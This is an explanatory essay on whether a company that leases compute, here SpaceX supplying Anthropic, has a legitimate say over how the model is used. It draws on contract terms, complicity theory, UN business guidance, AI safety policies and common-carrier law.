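# Does the owner of a frontier model's compute have a legitimate say over how the model is used?

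## What compute owners supply, and the statement that raised the question

In the AI industry, compute means the chips, data centres and electric power that developers use to train and run their models. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, needs a great deal of it, both during training and for as long as people use the model. Many developers rent the hardware, sometimes from a company that sells a competing model, owns shares in the developer, or both.

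In May 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX, the rocket company he runs, could take back the compute it had just leased to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. No public document shows that the signed contract contains such a term. Still, a supplier able to withdraw a large part of a leading developer's capacity had claimed a right to judge how that developer's AI behaves. Every developer that rents compute faces the questions of whether the hardware's owner may do that, by what standard, and who could overrule it.

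### What a model needs, and who supplies it

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, until the model answers well. Each round of adjustment requires arithmetic on a huge number of parameters, and a training run repeats these rounds over trillions of words of text. One chip would need many lifetimes to finish, so developers connect tens of thousands of chips with links fast enough for all of them to work on the same run.

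Serving the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less arithmetic per request than training. But the model runs again for every fragment of text it produces for every user, so the total cost grows with the model's popularity. Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* put training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude at $5.93 billion or more. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than its hardware could deliver.

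People usually measure a data centre's size by the power it draws. Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025) cites a US government figure that a gigawatt from a power plant supplies roughly 350,000 homes, and reports that the deal was for well over one gigawatt. Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that SpaceX leased to Anthropic, provides more than 300 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 homes.

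Delivering a model like Claude to users involves several kinds of business. Nvidia and AMD design and sell graphics processing units (GPUs), Amazon designs its own chip, Trainium, and Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) with help from Broadcom. A data-centre owner installs the chips and supplies the building, cooling and power. A cloud provider rents out the machines, along with software to manage them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both own data centres and provide cloud services. The developer trains and runs its model on the rented machines and sells access to business customers, who build the model into products for their own users. Anthropic had over 300,000 business customers by October 2025, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025).

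Each link in this chain has its own contract, and a compute owner normally has one only with the developer. If a bank runs a help desk on Claude and one of the bank's customers misuses it, SpaceX has no agreement with the bank or the customer. It can complain to Anthropic, but the only thing it can withdraw by itself is Anthropic's capacity, which also serves everybody else.

### Owning, renting, and renting from a shareholder

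Some developers, such as Google, own the machines they train on. SpaceX joined them in February 2026 when it acquired Musk's AI company xAI, which it now runs as SpaceXAI. In May, SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II, a larger site in Memphis; the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. Nobody upstream can turn off these developers' data centres, though they still have to buy chips.

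Anthropic used to rely entirely on cloud providers, and some of its suppliers own part of it. Amazon had invested $8 billion by October 2025 and Google about $3 billion. AMD has since committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and to supply capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion. Reuters (2026) reported the AMD deal in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, based on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has also made deals with AMD and Nvidia, part of the same pattern of suppliers and developers investing in one another.

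A supplier that owns shares in the developer gains when the developer grows, so it has a reason to keep providing compute. But it may also sell a rival model, which gives it a reason to withhold compute. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers, distributors, customers and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, but the warning does not list it as an investor.

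A plan called Anthropic Direct falls between renting and owning. Outside partners provide the land and power for a data centre and run it day to day, while Anthropic leases the chips separately. The aim, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, is to depend less on suppliers that are also rivals. Anthropic still doesn't own the chips or the building, but they belong to more than one company, so a developer that loses one supplier in a dispute may keep what the others provide.

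### How a supply contract ends

A cloud contract usually includes an acceptable-use policy, which lists what the customer may not do with the service, such as breaking the law or attacking other people's computers. The policy gives the provider a standard that the customer has agreed to. The provider's options for responding to a violation depend on the rest of the contract, which may allow it to suspend the service or end the agreement.

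Lawyers distinguish two ways of ending a contract. In termination for cause, one side leaves because the other broke a stated condition. The side that leaves has to name the condition and, if the dispute reaches a court, show that the breach occurred. Many contracts also give the other side time to fix, or "cure," the breach first. Termination for convenience requires no reason, usually only a period of notice, so there is little to dispute afterwards except whether the notice was long enough.

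Anthropic's contracts include both exits for cause and exits on notice. In the draft that Reuters saw in September 2026, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure with six partners, and about 80 per cent of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Anthropic can leave its $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft only if Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to cure it. That term doesn't settle what Microsoft may do if Anthropic is in breach. The equipment leases connected with Broadcom, worth $161.2 billion, bind both sides unless one of them defaults. Together with the minimum payments to Google and Amazon, these commitments total $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80 per cent of the $518 billion. Most of the rest is the SpaceX deal, which was largely cancellable on 90 days' notice.

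So the supplier whose chief executive spoke of taking the compute back could also exit most easily. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) drew the same contrast between Musk and the heads of the big clouds.

### The deal, the posts and the filings

On 12 February 2026, after Anthropic raised $30 billion, Musk wrote that its AI hated whites, Asians, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil". Three months later, each side had something the other wanted. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at an 80-fold annual rate, so it was rationing customers' usage. SpaceX had a data centre that Grok's users had never filled, and it was about to sell shares to the public. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* also cites Musk's feud with OpenAI, whose leaders he was suing, as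 a motive.

The companies announced the deal on 6 May. Anthropic wrote that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and raised the usage limits for Claude's paying subscribers the same day. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) discussed at length the chips and the data centres in orbit that the two companies might develop together. Neither announcement gave the deal's price, its length or the terms for ending it, and neither mentioned any condition about harm.

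Musk stated the condition on X. He first explained that he had changed his mind after spending much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff. He wanted to learn what they do to ensure Claude is good for humanity, and he came away impressed. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes him as writing that nobody had "set off my evil detector". After the meetings he was content to lease Colossus 1, because SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to Colossus II. In a second post soon afterwards, he wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that take the right steps to ensure their AI is good for humanity, just as it launches competitors' satellites on fair terms. He added that SpaceX kept the right to "reclaim the compute" from any such company whose AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

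This last sentence is the reclaim statement. Musk worded it as a policy for AI companies in general, and Anthropic was the first big customer it applied to. Google has since also rented capacity from SpaceX, for $920 million a month starting in October 2026.

Commentators noticed at once that the sentence left a lot out. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called the arrangement a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, pointed out that the press release had no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. One of the investors she interviewed, Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, thought the wording mattered less than the man who would apply it, but still gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of surviving two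 years.

SpaceX disclosed the first concrete terms when it filed its prospectus on 20 May. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. The deal had also expanded to cover part of Colossus II. The filed price came to $15 billion a year, compared with the $3 billion to $4 billion an analyst had estimated from the announcement alone.

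Eight days later, Musk made the same deal sound much smaller. He wrote that SpaceX had not made a multi-year commitment. The deal was a "180 day lease", after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX had asked for the short term. NDTV (2026) quotes the rest of the post, in which Musk promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" and to give it "a reasonable off-ramp", but said that SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce. This time, his reason for a possible recall was SpaceX's own need for the hardware, not harm.

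On 1 June SpaceX amended its prospectus, and the new wording largely reconciled the post with the filing. The right to give notice would begin only after the first three months, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported. With the 90-day notice period, the deal would last at least about 180 days.

SpaceX also had to explain to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, why it had not filed the contracts themselves, since companies must file any contract on which their business substantially depends. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) presents SpaceX's answer alongside the later filings. SpaceX's lawyers argued that the company did not depend on Anthropic in that sense, because other customers would readily take the capacity and either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".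 They wrote that SpaceX had negotiated the right to leave partly for flexibility. The letter shows why SpaceX wanted that right, or at least the reason it gave the regulator.

Musk offered stronger reassurance in July. SpaceXAI had just released Grok 4.5, a direct competitor to Claude, and people on X were speculating that the company would now end Anthropic's lease. On 9 July Musk replied that he would never cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly". Asianet Newsable reports that he cited his companies' record of helping competitors through open patents, access to Tesla's chargers and fair satellite launches. In the same exchange he admitted that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic's prospects.

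The draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September put Anthropic's possible spending with SpaceX at $84.5 billion. The version that Anthropic published on 26 October raised this to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The larger figure is a maximum, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* warns against reading it as guaranteed revenue. The October version also changed the exit terms, so that one agreement cannot be cancelled until January 2027 and another until March 2027. After those dates, either side may leave on 90 days' notice.

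Published estimates differ on the earliest date each agreement could end. Cape Fear Advisors puts it in early April 2027 for the first agreement and at the end of May for the second, while Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts it at the end of April and the end of June. The estimates differ only in which day of the month they count from, because the filing gives months but no days. Counting from the first and last days of each month gives a range of 1 April to 1 May for the first agreement and 30 May to 29 June for the second.

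Nobody has reported a cancellation notice. According to an unconfirmed November account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, the company would leave SpaceX by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would take the capacity back if Anthropic left, but he expected the opposite. On 18 November, at a New York Times conference, he said that Anthropic would very probably stay and wanted much more capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*.

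### What a harm condition could add

Suppose that the contracts do contain the condition in the reclaim statement. What SpaceX gains by it depends on the date.

The filed terms give neither side a right to leave on notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Until then, the condition could matter a great deal, because it could let SpaceX terminate for cause.

After those dates the condition adds much less, because SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason or proving anything about Claude. At most, the condition could let it leave 90 days sooner. That would probably save no money, since SpaceX can give notice without a penalty if the June letter to the SEC still describes the contracts. But an owner who believed a model was doing serious damage would want to stop supplying it within hours. A developer would worry about losing access that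 quickly, because moving its work to other machines takes time.

The same reasoning applied in May, but over a shorter period. Under the June terms, either side could have given notice from about August 2026. The October terms moved that date to January. SpaceX thus accepted a longer wait before it could leave by giving notice, and its harm condition, if it has one, covers more time than it did when Musk announced it.

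These points are inferred from summaries because the full contracts are not public. A prospectus gives the main terms in a few sentences, and a period it calls non-cancellable may still allow termination for breach, as the Microsoft and Broadcom agreements do. SpaceX may also have an ordinary acceptable-use policy that lets it suspend a customer for illegal conduct, which would cover some of the same cases as the reclaim statement. If the contracts contain neither provision, the reclaim statement does not let SpaceX end them before the notice right begins.

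Anyone who treats Musk's posts as terms of the deal has to treat all of them that way. The "reasonable off-ramp" of May and the promise of July appeared in the same place as the reclaim statement, and just as informally. An overnight shutdown in the name of humanity would be hard to reconcile with either, and the July promise, as Asianet Newsable reported it, had no exception for a model that does harm. Together, the posts suggest that SpaceX might take the compute back for cause or for its own use, but not abruptly, which is too imprecise to satisfy a contract lawyer.

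The notice right gives SpaceX leverage even if the harm condition does not exist, because a supplier that may leave without a reason can ask for things in return for staying. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could use the exit to raise the rent steeply. Musk replied on 8 November that SpaceX is exposed too, since its income will fall if compute becomes plentiful and cheap. *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese report from 金融界, covers the exchange. Musk's point has some support, since one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, brought in 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But SpaceX could use the exit just as well to influence conduct. It could ask Anthropic to change how Claude behaves, and mention the notice period, without invoking harm to humanity.

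### Three senses of a legitimate say

Asking whether SpaceX has a legitimate say over Claude conflates three things. SpaceX may have a legal right to make a decision, which means that the law, including the contract, allows it. It may have moral permission, which means the decision wrongs no one. Or it may have legitimate authority, which means other people have reason to accept the decision as binding, even if they would have decided differently.

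Under the filed terms, SpaceX could, for example, give 90 days' notice on both agreements in April 2027 and announce that it was doing so because Claude harms humanity. The notice period would have opened by then, and the contract as summarised requires no reason, so even a bad one would not invalidate the termination.

Moral permission is less certain. Anthropic may have planned around Musk's promise of an off-ramp. If SpaceX refuses to allow more than the 90 days, Anthropic can fairly say that SpaceX has wronged it, whether or not a court would agree. If SpaceX allows plenty of time and no one loses by the move, Anthropic no longer has that complaint.

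Even then, SpaceX would lack authority over the question it claims to have answered. Anthropic could move Claude to Amazon's data centres, and SpaceX's judgment that the model is harmful would not oblige Amazon to turn it away, though Amazon might find SpaceX's evidence persuasive.

If SpaceX made the decision earlier, in December 2026, it would be inside the non-cancellable periods. If the contracts also contained no harm condition, SpaceX would probably breach them by shutting the machines down. But if Claude really were helping someone to kill people on a large scale, few would say that SpaceX had wronged Anthropic by doing so.

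## The case for letting compute owners set conditions

Few people would blame SpaceX for breaking a contract to stop a mass killing, but a defender of the reclaim statement must also show that a compute owner may set conditions before anyone comes to harm, and may act on them even if the developer disagrees. One argument starts from ownership of the machines, and another from the responsibility of anyone who supplies the means of a wrong. A third argument, based on safety, is that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous model if its developer won't.

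### Ownership and agreement

The argument from property and freedom of contract runs as follows.

1. A company that owns a data centre may, within the law, decline to lease it to a particular developer.
2. If the company may decline altogether, it may instead offer the lease on a condition. The developer can turn the offer down, and is then no worse off than if the company had refused to deal.
3. A developer that accepts the offer, knowing the condition and free to refuse it, has agreed to comply with it.
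4. The company may therefore set the condition, and take the machines back if the developer breaks it.

This argument doesn't require the owner to be wise, or even right. A data-centre owner might refuse to host gambling sites because its founder dislikes gambling. A gambling company that signs the contract anyway can't complain later that the founder's views are old-fashioned. Every acceptable-use policy works this way, including Anthropic's policy for its own customers.

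The reclaim statement may fail at the third step because it is only a public statement. Unless the signed contracts contain the same condition, Anthropic never agreed to it. If they don't, SpaceX would have to wait until it can end the current lease by giving notice, then offer a new one that includes the condition.

Even then, Anthropic would have to know what it was accepting. "Do not host gambling" is clear enough to agree to, but two companies could both promise not to "harm humanity" while one thinks the promise covers help with nerve agents and the other thinks it also covers the model's political opinions.

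### Sharing responsibility for harm

Ownership explains why a company may withdraw its machines. An argument from complicity would show that it sometimes ought to.

1. Whoever knowingly and voluntarily contributes to a serious wrong by someone else shares responsibility for it.
2. A company contributes to such a wrong if a developer or user commits it with a model running on the company's machines.
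3. Once the company learns of the wrong, it contributes knowingly for as long as it leaves the machines on.
4. A company may stop doing what makes it share responsibility for a serious wrong, so it may reserve the right to stop when it signs the lease.

Lepora and Goodin (2017) give the most detailed account of the first premise in *On complicity and compromise*. They define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that helps cause it, or could. People who carry out the wrong together are all principals, which makes them more than complicit. Someone whose involvement has no causal effect, such as a person who pardons a wrong that is already over, may be less than complicit.

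Blame comes in degrees on this account. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives the formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing and knew the act was wrong. Badness is how serious the main wrong was. Contribution covers, among other things, how essential the help was, how close it was to the final act and whether the helper could reverse it. Shared purpose is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

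Suppose a group uses Claude, running on Colossus 1, to plan a nerve-agent attack. If SpaceX doesn't know and has no reason to know, it has zero responsibility and therefore zero blame, however terrible the attack. If the police tell SpaceX and it does nothing, its responsibility rises. The first half of the formula is then no longer zero, so SpaceX carries some blame even though it doesn't share the group's purpose. Refusing to look wouldn't protect SpaceX, because Lepora and Goodin also count what a contributor should have known.

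In practice SpaceX would call Anthropic, and Anthropic would close the group's account. SpaceX would then no longer be contributing to a wrong, and would have no reason to switch off a data centre that serves everyone else. The argument from complicity gives an owner grounds to withdraw only when the developer knows about a serious harm and can't or won't stop it. Even then the owner is two steps removed from the act, behind the user and the developer. The electricity company is further removed, though it too could learn about the attack from the newspaper. The formula gives each of them a smaller share of the blame, but it doesn't set a threshold below which a share is too small to justify cutting anyone off.

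The law is less demanding of suppliers in some countries than in others. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, explains that in the United Kingdom and the Commonwealth, an accomplice need only know that their acts will tend to help the crime, while the dominant rule in the United States requires the accomplice to intend to help it. An American compute owner appalled by a user's crime would therefore probably not be a criminal accomplice under US law, though it might still deserve moral blame. International criminal law is closer to the British standard, since it requires knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime.

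The best reason to write a harm condition into the lease is that it lets the owner leave without breaking a promise if it learns that the developer is knowingly allowing a serious harm. Without the condition, an owner that has promised to stay until a certain date would have to either break that promise or take part in the wrong.

### What a company with leverage should do first

A company that finds a customer is causing harm has options other than withdrawing supply. The United Nations describes them in its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set standards for companies but are not themselves law.

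Under Principle 19, a company's response to a harm should depend on how it is involved. A company that causes the harm should stop. One that contributes to somebody else's harm should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. A company whose products or services are only linked to the harm through a business relationship should weigh its leverage, the importance of the relationship, the severity of the abuse and whether ending the relationship would itself damage people's rights.

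Leverage here means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. A company should use the leverage it has and, if it lacks leverage, look for ways to gain it, for instance by offering incentives or working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing credible assessments of the effects of leaving.

If an owner leases machines to a developer it has no reason to suspect, it is at most linked to what the model does. If it knows of a harm and keeps the machines running, it looks much more like a contributor. In both cases the owner has considerable leverage because it can threaten to withdraw the machines, and under Principle 19 it should use that leverage.

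The United Nations also advises that a company can reduce risks as early as the drafting of its contracts, which supports putting a harm condition in the lease. It says a company should also publish a policy, approved by its most senior people and informed by experts, that tells business partners what it expects of them. Musk is senior and his posts were public, but they didn't tell Anthropic what SpaceX expected. They also gave withdrawal as the response to harm, with no step in between, whereas under Principle 19 a company should consider withdrawal when leverage has failed.

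Principle 19 recognises that ending a business relationship is harder for a company that depends on it. SpaceX could hardly claim to depend on Anthropic, since it told the SEC that other customers would readily take Anthropic's capacity. But people who rely on Claude might suffer if SpaceX withdrew abruptly, and SpaceX would have to consider that harm too.

Governments have since agreed on guidance specifically for AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It applies the OECD's existing standards for multinational companies to AI. *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance* describes it as a tool for companies that invest in AI, develop it or use it. SpaceX develops and uses AI itself, and Amazon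 and Google also invest in Anthropic, so all three belong to the intended audience, whether or not compute owners in general do. The campaign group OECD Watch, in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, calls the guidance useful but criticises it for failing to identify many of the risks AI poses to people and the environment. A compute owner would have to look elsewhere for much of its definition of harm.

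### A check on developers that rewrite their own pledges

The safety argument doesn't depend on whether the owner would be to blame.

1. A frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe that no court could put right afterwards.
2. Governments do not yet reliably prevent this, and a developer can rewrite the promises it makes about its own conduct.
3. If two parties can each stop a dangerous model, one may catch what the other misses.
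4. A compute owner can stop a model from running on its machines, so the public is safer if the owner keeps the right to do so.

Anthropic has supplied evidence for the second premise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without this language.

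Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Governments had also moved slowly, and safety discussions had yet to make meaningful progress at the US federal level. The company now sets itself public goals, grades its own progress towards them, and publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

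Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause changed less than it might seem. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and that a footnote in the old policy already let it lower them if competitors didn't match them. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise nobody will honour. But they worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that the company "will effectively be grading its own homework".

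Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, it will hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match them. Otherwise it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. So the commitment doesn't apply in a close race against careless rivals, when an outside check would be most valuable.

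A compute owner could provide a second check for dangers the developer misses. If the developer misses one danger in ten, and the owner independently misses half of those, only one in twenty gets past both. But this works only if the owner looks for dangers itself. If it knows only what the developer tells it, it will miss whatever the developer missed. A second party with a veto can also stop a harmless model by mistake, so false alarms increase.

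The bigger difficulty is that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic changed its policy for this reason. The same thing happens if SpaceX stops Anthropic and nobody stops the others, and SpaceX would also be stopping a competitor of its own Grok models. Anthropic agrees that developers need outside judges, but it thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. A single compute owner overseeing one large customer is a poor substitute for that.

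A more modest version avoids much of this. SpaceX could require in the lease that Anthropic publish its Risk Reports on time and submit them to outside review. Anthropic could then no longer drop those promises just by revising its policy, and SpaceX wouldn't have to decide for itself whether Claude was dangerous.

### When the customer can go elsewhere

One objection is that a developer that loses one supplier will buy compute from another, so the harm will happen anyway.

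Anthropic has tried to set similar conditions as a supplier. In early 2026 it refused new wording in its contract with the US Department of Defense because it thought the wording conflicted with its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reports that OpenAI agreed to "all lawful use" of its models within 24 hours of the department's ultimatum.

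The customer had indeed gone elsewhere, and quickly. But OpenAI then faced a backlash from its own staff and the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company shouldn't have rushed, and OpenAI announced revised terms that barred mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. So the replacement supplier ended up with limits much like the ones the department had tried to escape, though IHRB notes doubts about whether such clauses would hold in practice. One case proves little, and the backlash probably mattered more than the refusal did, but the case does show that a public refusal can change what the next supplier is willing to sell.

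The case also makes it awkward for Anthropic to object on principle to suppliers' conditions, since it fought its own government to keep conditions it had set. It could fairly reply that its conditions named particular uses and that the department knew what they were.

Another answer to the objection is that someone can be an accomplice without making any difference to whether the crime happens. Kutz argues this with the example of a helper who gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first set breaks. The burglar never needs the spare set, but the helper is still complicit. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, describes a villain who collects hundreds of small donations to hire an assassin, raising far more than the job costs. No single donation was necessary, yet it seems absurd to excuse every donor.

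These examples are weaker evidence about compute than they appear, because the donors wanted the murder and the helper was equipping a burglar. In earlier work, Kutz traced an accomplice's responsibility to an intention to take part in the wrong. Bazargan-Forward traces it to having authorised someone to act on one's behalf. A company that leases out machines to earn rent has done neither. Lepora and Goodin's account fits such a company better, because it covers contributions that would be necessary in some of the ways the wrong might happen. SpaceX's machines could be such a contribution even if Amazon had spare ones, because Amazon might also refuse to lease them.

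So an owner may have a moral reason to withdraw even when the developer can find another supplier. But that reason concerns the owner's own conduct, and withdrawing would not help the victims. Gardner (2006), in *Complicity and causality*, describes the view that one's hands "must remain clean even as the world falls", and finds something puzzling in a morality divided up this way. The safety argument is weaker here than the argument from complicity, because it depends entirely on results. If Claude moves to another data centre within a week, SpaceX's withdrawal protects the public for a week at most. Acting together with other suppliers, as Principle 19 suggests, would do more.

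### Refusing supply and directing conduct

The ownership argument infers a right to set conditions from a right to refuse, but this inference is weaker than it looks. A landlord may decline to rent out her spare room, but it doesn't follow that she may rent it on condition that the lodger votes as she tells him, even though he could live somewhere else. Her right to refuse protects her control of the room, and she would be using it to control his vote, which was never hers.

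A compute owner can refuse to run a model that helps people make nerve agents, which keeps its machines from contributing to a particular harm. Asking Anthropic to retrain Claude to give different answers about politics, however, would be using the machines as leverage to direct the developer's conduct. Musk's complaint in February 2026 about Claude's supposed prejudices makes this worry plausible.

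Defenders of the owner can reply that every condition directs somebody. A rule against using the owner's machines for fraud directs customers' behavior, and few people object to it. Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights goes further, since it says companies should change their partners' wrongful practices, which is direction in the ordinary sense.

The limit on a compute owner's say is better set by the harm its machines would contribute to than by whether it imposes conditions or simply refuses service. The owner may name such a harm in advance and refuse to be part of it, leaving the developer to decide how to prevent it. Under SpaceX's lease to Anthropic, for example, Anthropic might close accounts, add a filter or retrain the model, and SpaceX would have no reason to care which. SpaceX would overstep if it dictated the remedy when others would work as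 well, or if it used the lease to settle a quarrel unrelated to its machines.

On this test the reclaim statement is too broad as worded, because it covers harm by a developer's AI wherever that AI is running. If Claude did harm while running in one of Amazon's data centres, SpaceX could take back machines that weren't involved. SpaceX might answer that it had helped to train the model, if Anthropic used its machines for that. That would be a real contribution, but switching the machines off wouldn't undo it. SpaceX could still refuse to help train the next model.

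### Agreement when compute is scarce

The ownership argument also depends on the developer having been free to say no, but Anthropic was short of compute when it signed with SpaceX. A company in that position may accept terms it would otherwise have rejected, so its signature is weak evidence that it thought them reasonable.

The agreement still matters even though Anthropic made it when compute was scarce. SpaceX hadn't caused Anthropic's shortage, and Anthropic was a large company that could afford good lawyers and had other suppliers. A hard bargain of this kind normally binds both sides in law, and a developer that takes the machines can't ignore the terms it finds inconvenient.

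Scarcity of compute does weaken the claim that the developer accepted the owner as a judge. With plenty of suppliers, the developer might still have agreed to some conditions but not others. Anthropic would very likely accept any supplier's ban on helping people build biological weapons, since it already maintains safeguards against that. It would be much less likely to freely let a competitor decide whether Claude had harmed humanity, with no definition of harm and no right to appeal.

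This objection doesn't apply to the argument from complicity, because nobody needs a customer's consent to stop helping with a serious wrong. But an owner that relies on complicity has to show that there was a serious wrong and that its machines contributed to it. It is easier to point to a contract that Anthropic signed, but a shutdown would also affect the businesses that build on Claude, which didn't sign it.

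## The case for supplying every lawful developer on equal terms

One way to protect the businesses that build on Claude from a shutdown is to require companies that rent out compute to serve every developer that pays and obeys the law, on the same terms. Lawyers call this kind of duty common carriage, and it long predates computers. Courts, regulators and the developers themselves would deal with what the models do.

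### What carriers owed the public

In the Middle Ages, English courts required blacksmiths, innkeepers, millers and ferrymen to serve whoever came. A traveller whose horse lost a shoe might be a day's walk from the next forge. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* traces this duty into American law on railways, telegraphs, telephones, energy and banking. The English jurist Matthew Hale justified this kind of duty in 1670 by arguing that wharves and cranes the public needs are "affected with a public interest", so their owners can't treat them as purely private property or charge whatever they like.

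A farmer with only one railway nearby was in much the same position as the traveller, and a railway that favoured one shipper could ruin another. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned "undue or unreasonable" preferences on US railways, and Congress strengthened the Act in 1906. Railways had to provide transport to anyone who made a reasonable request.

The word "reasonable" left room for refusals. A carrier could turn away people who wouldn't pay, passengers when the coach was full, and anyone or anything that endangered other users or the service. The judge Joseph Story thought in 1835 that a steamboat's operator could refuse a suspected thief who had not yet stolen anything on board. By 1911 there were enough such cases for the lawyer Bruce Wyman to sort the valid reasons for refusal from the invalid ones. Habitual drunkenness could justify a refusal, but being disagreeable, unmannerly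 or "immoral" could not.

Disputes over telegraph and telephone service are closer to the question about Claude, because criminals used the companies' wires. In 1940 a federal court in Ohio sided with Western Union, which had cut off a customer for sending illegal gambling information from racetracks to bookmakers. The court also said the company had to stop once it knew, since anyone who knowingly assists such a scheme can be prosecuted. Five years later a New York court held that a telephone company may not refuse service on mere suspicion, or because a customer does something illegal that has nothing to do with the telephone. In 1909 an Iowa company won its case after disconnecting a man who kept breaking into his neighbours' calls, partly because it had first warned him and given him a chance to stop.

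If SpaceX were a common carrier under these rulings, it could warn and then cut off a developer that knowingly let criminals use its model. It couldn't cut off a developer on a hunch, or because Musk thinks Anthropic is "misanthropic". But SpaceX doesn't appear to have a common carrier's duties today. Ramzanali (2025), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, complains that policymakers have failed to regulate the cloud industry.

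### Rules for chips and clouds

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI industry into layers of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that a few firms dominate the first two. By Ramzanali's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take 62 per cent of cloud revenue. Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust suits brought after the damage is done.

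Their most drastic proposal is structural separation, under which a company that runs a cloud could not also build models or applications. It would sell computing capacity as a commodity, "like electricity", with no product of its own to favour. The precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying commodities, with one exception, for any company in which they had a stake. A literal copy of that rule would affect far more than SpaceX and Grok. Amazon and Google couldn't run Claude in their data centres unless they first sold their shares in Anthropic.

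The milder proposal is a nondiscrimination rule, under which a cloud company could keep its own models but would have to treat competitors' models the same way. It would have to accept every customer and publish uniform prices, because otherwise it could keep out an unwanted customer by quoting an impossible price. Chip designers and manufacturers would also have to serve their customers equally, at least while chips are scarce. Narechania and Sitaraman see a use for combining both proposals, since a cloud company with no models of its own could still choose which developers to serve.

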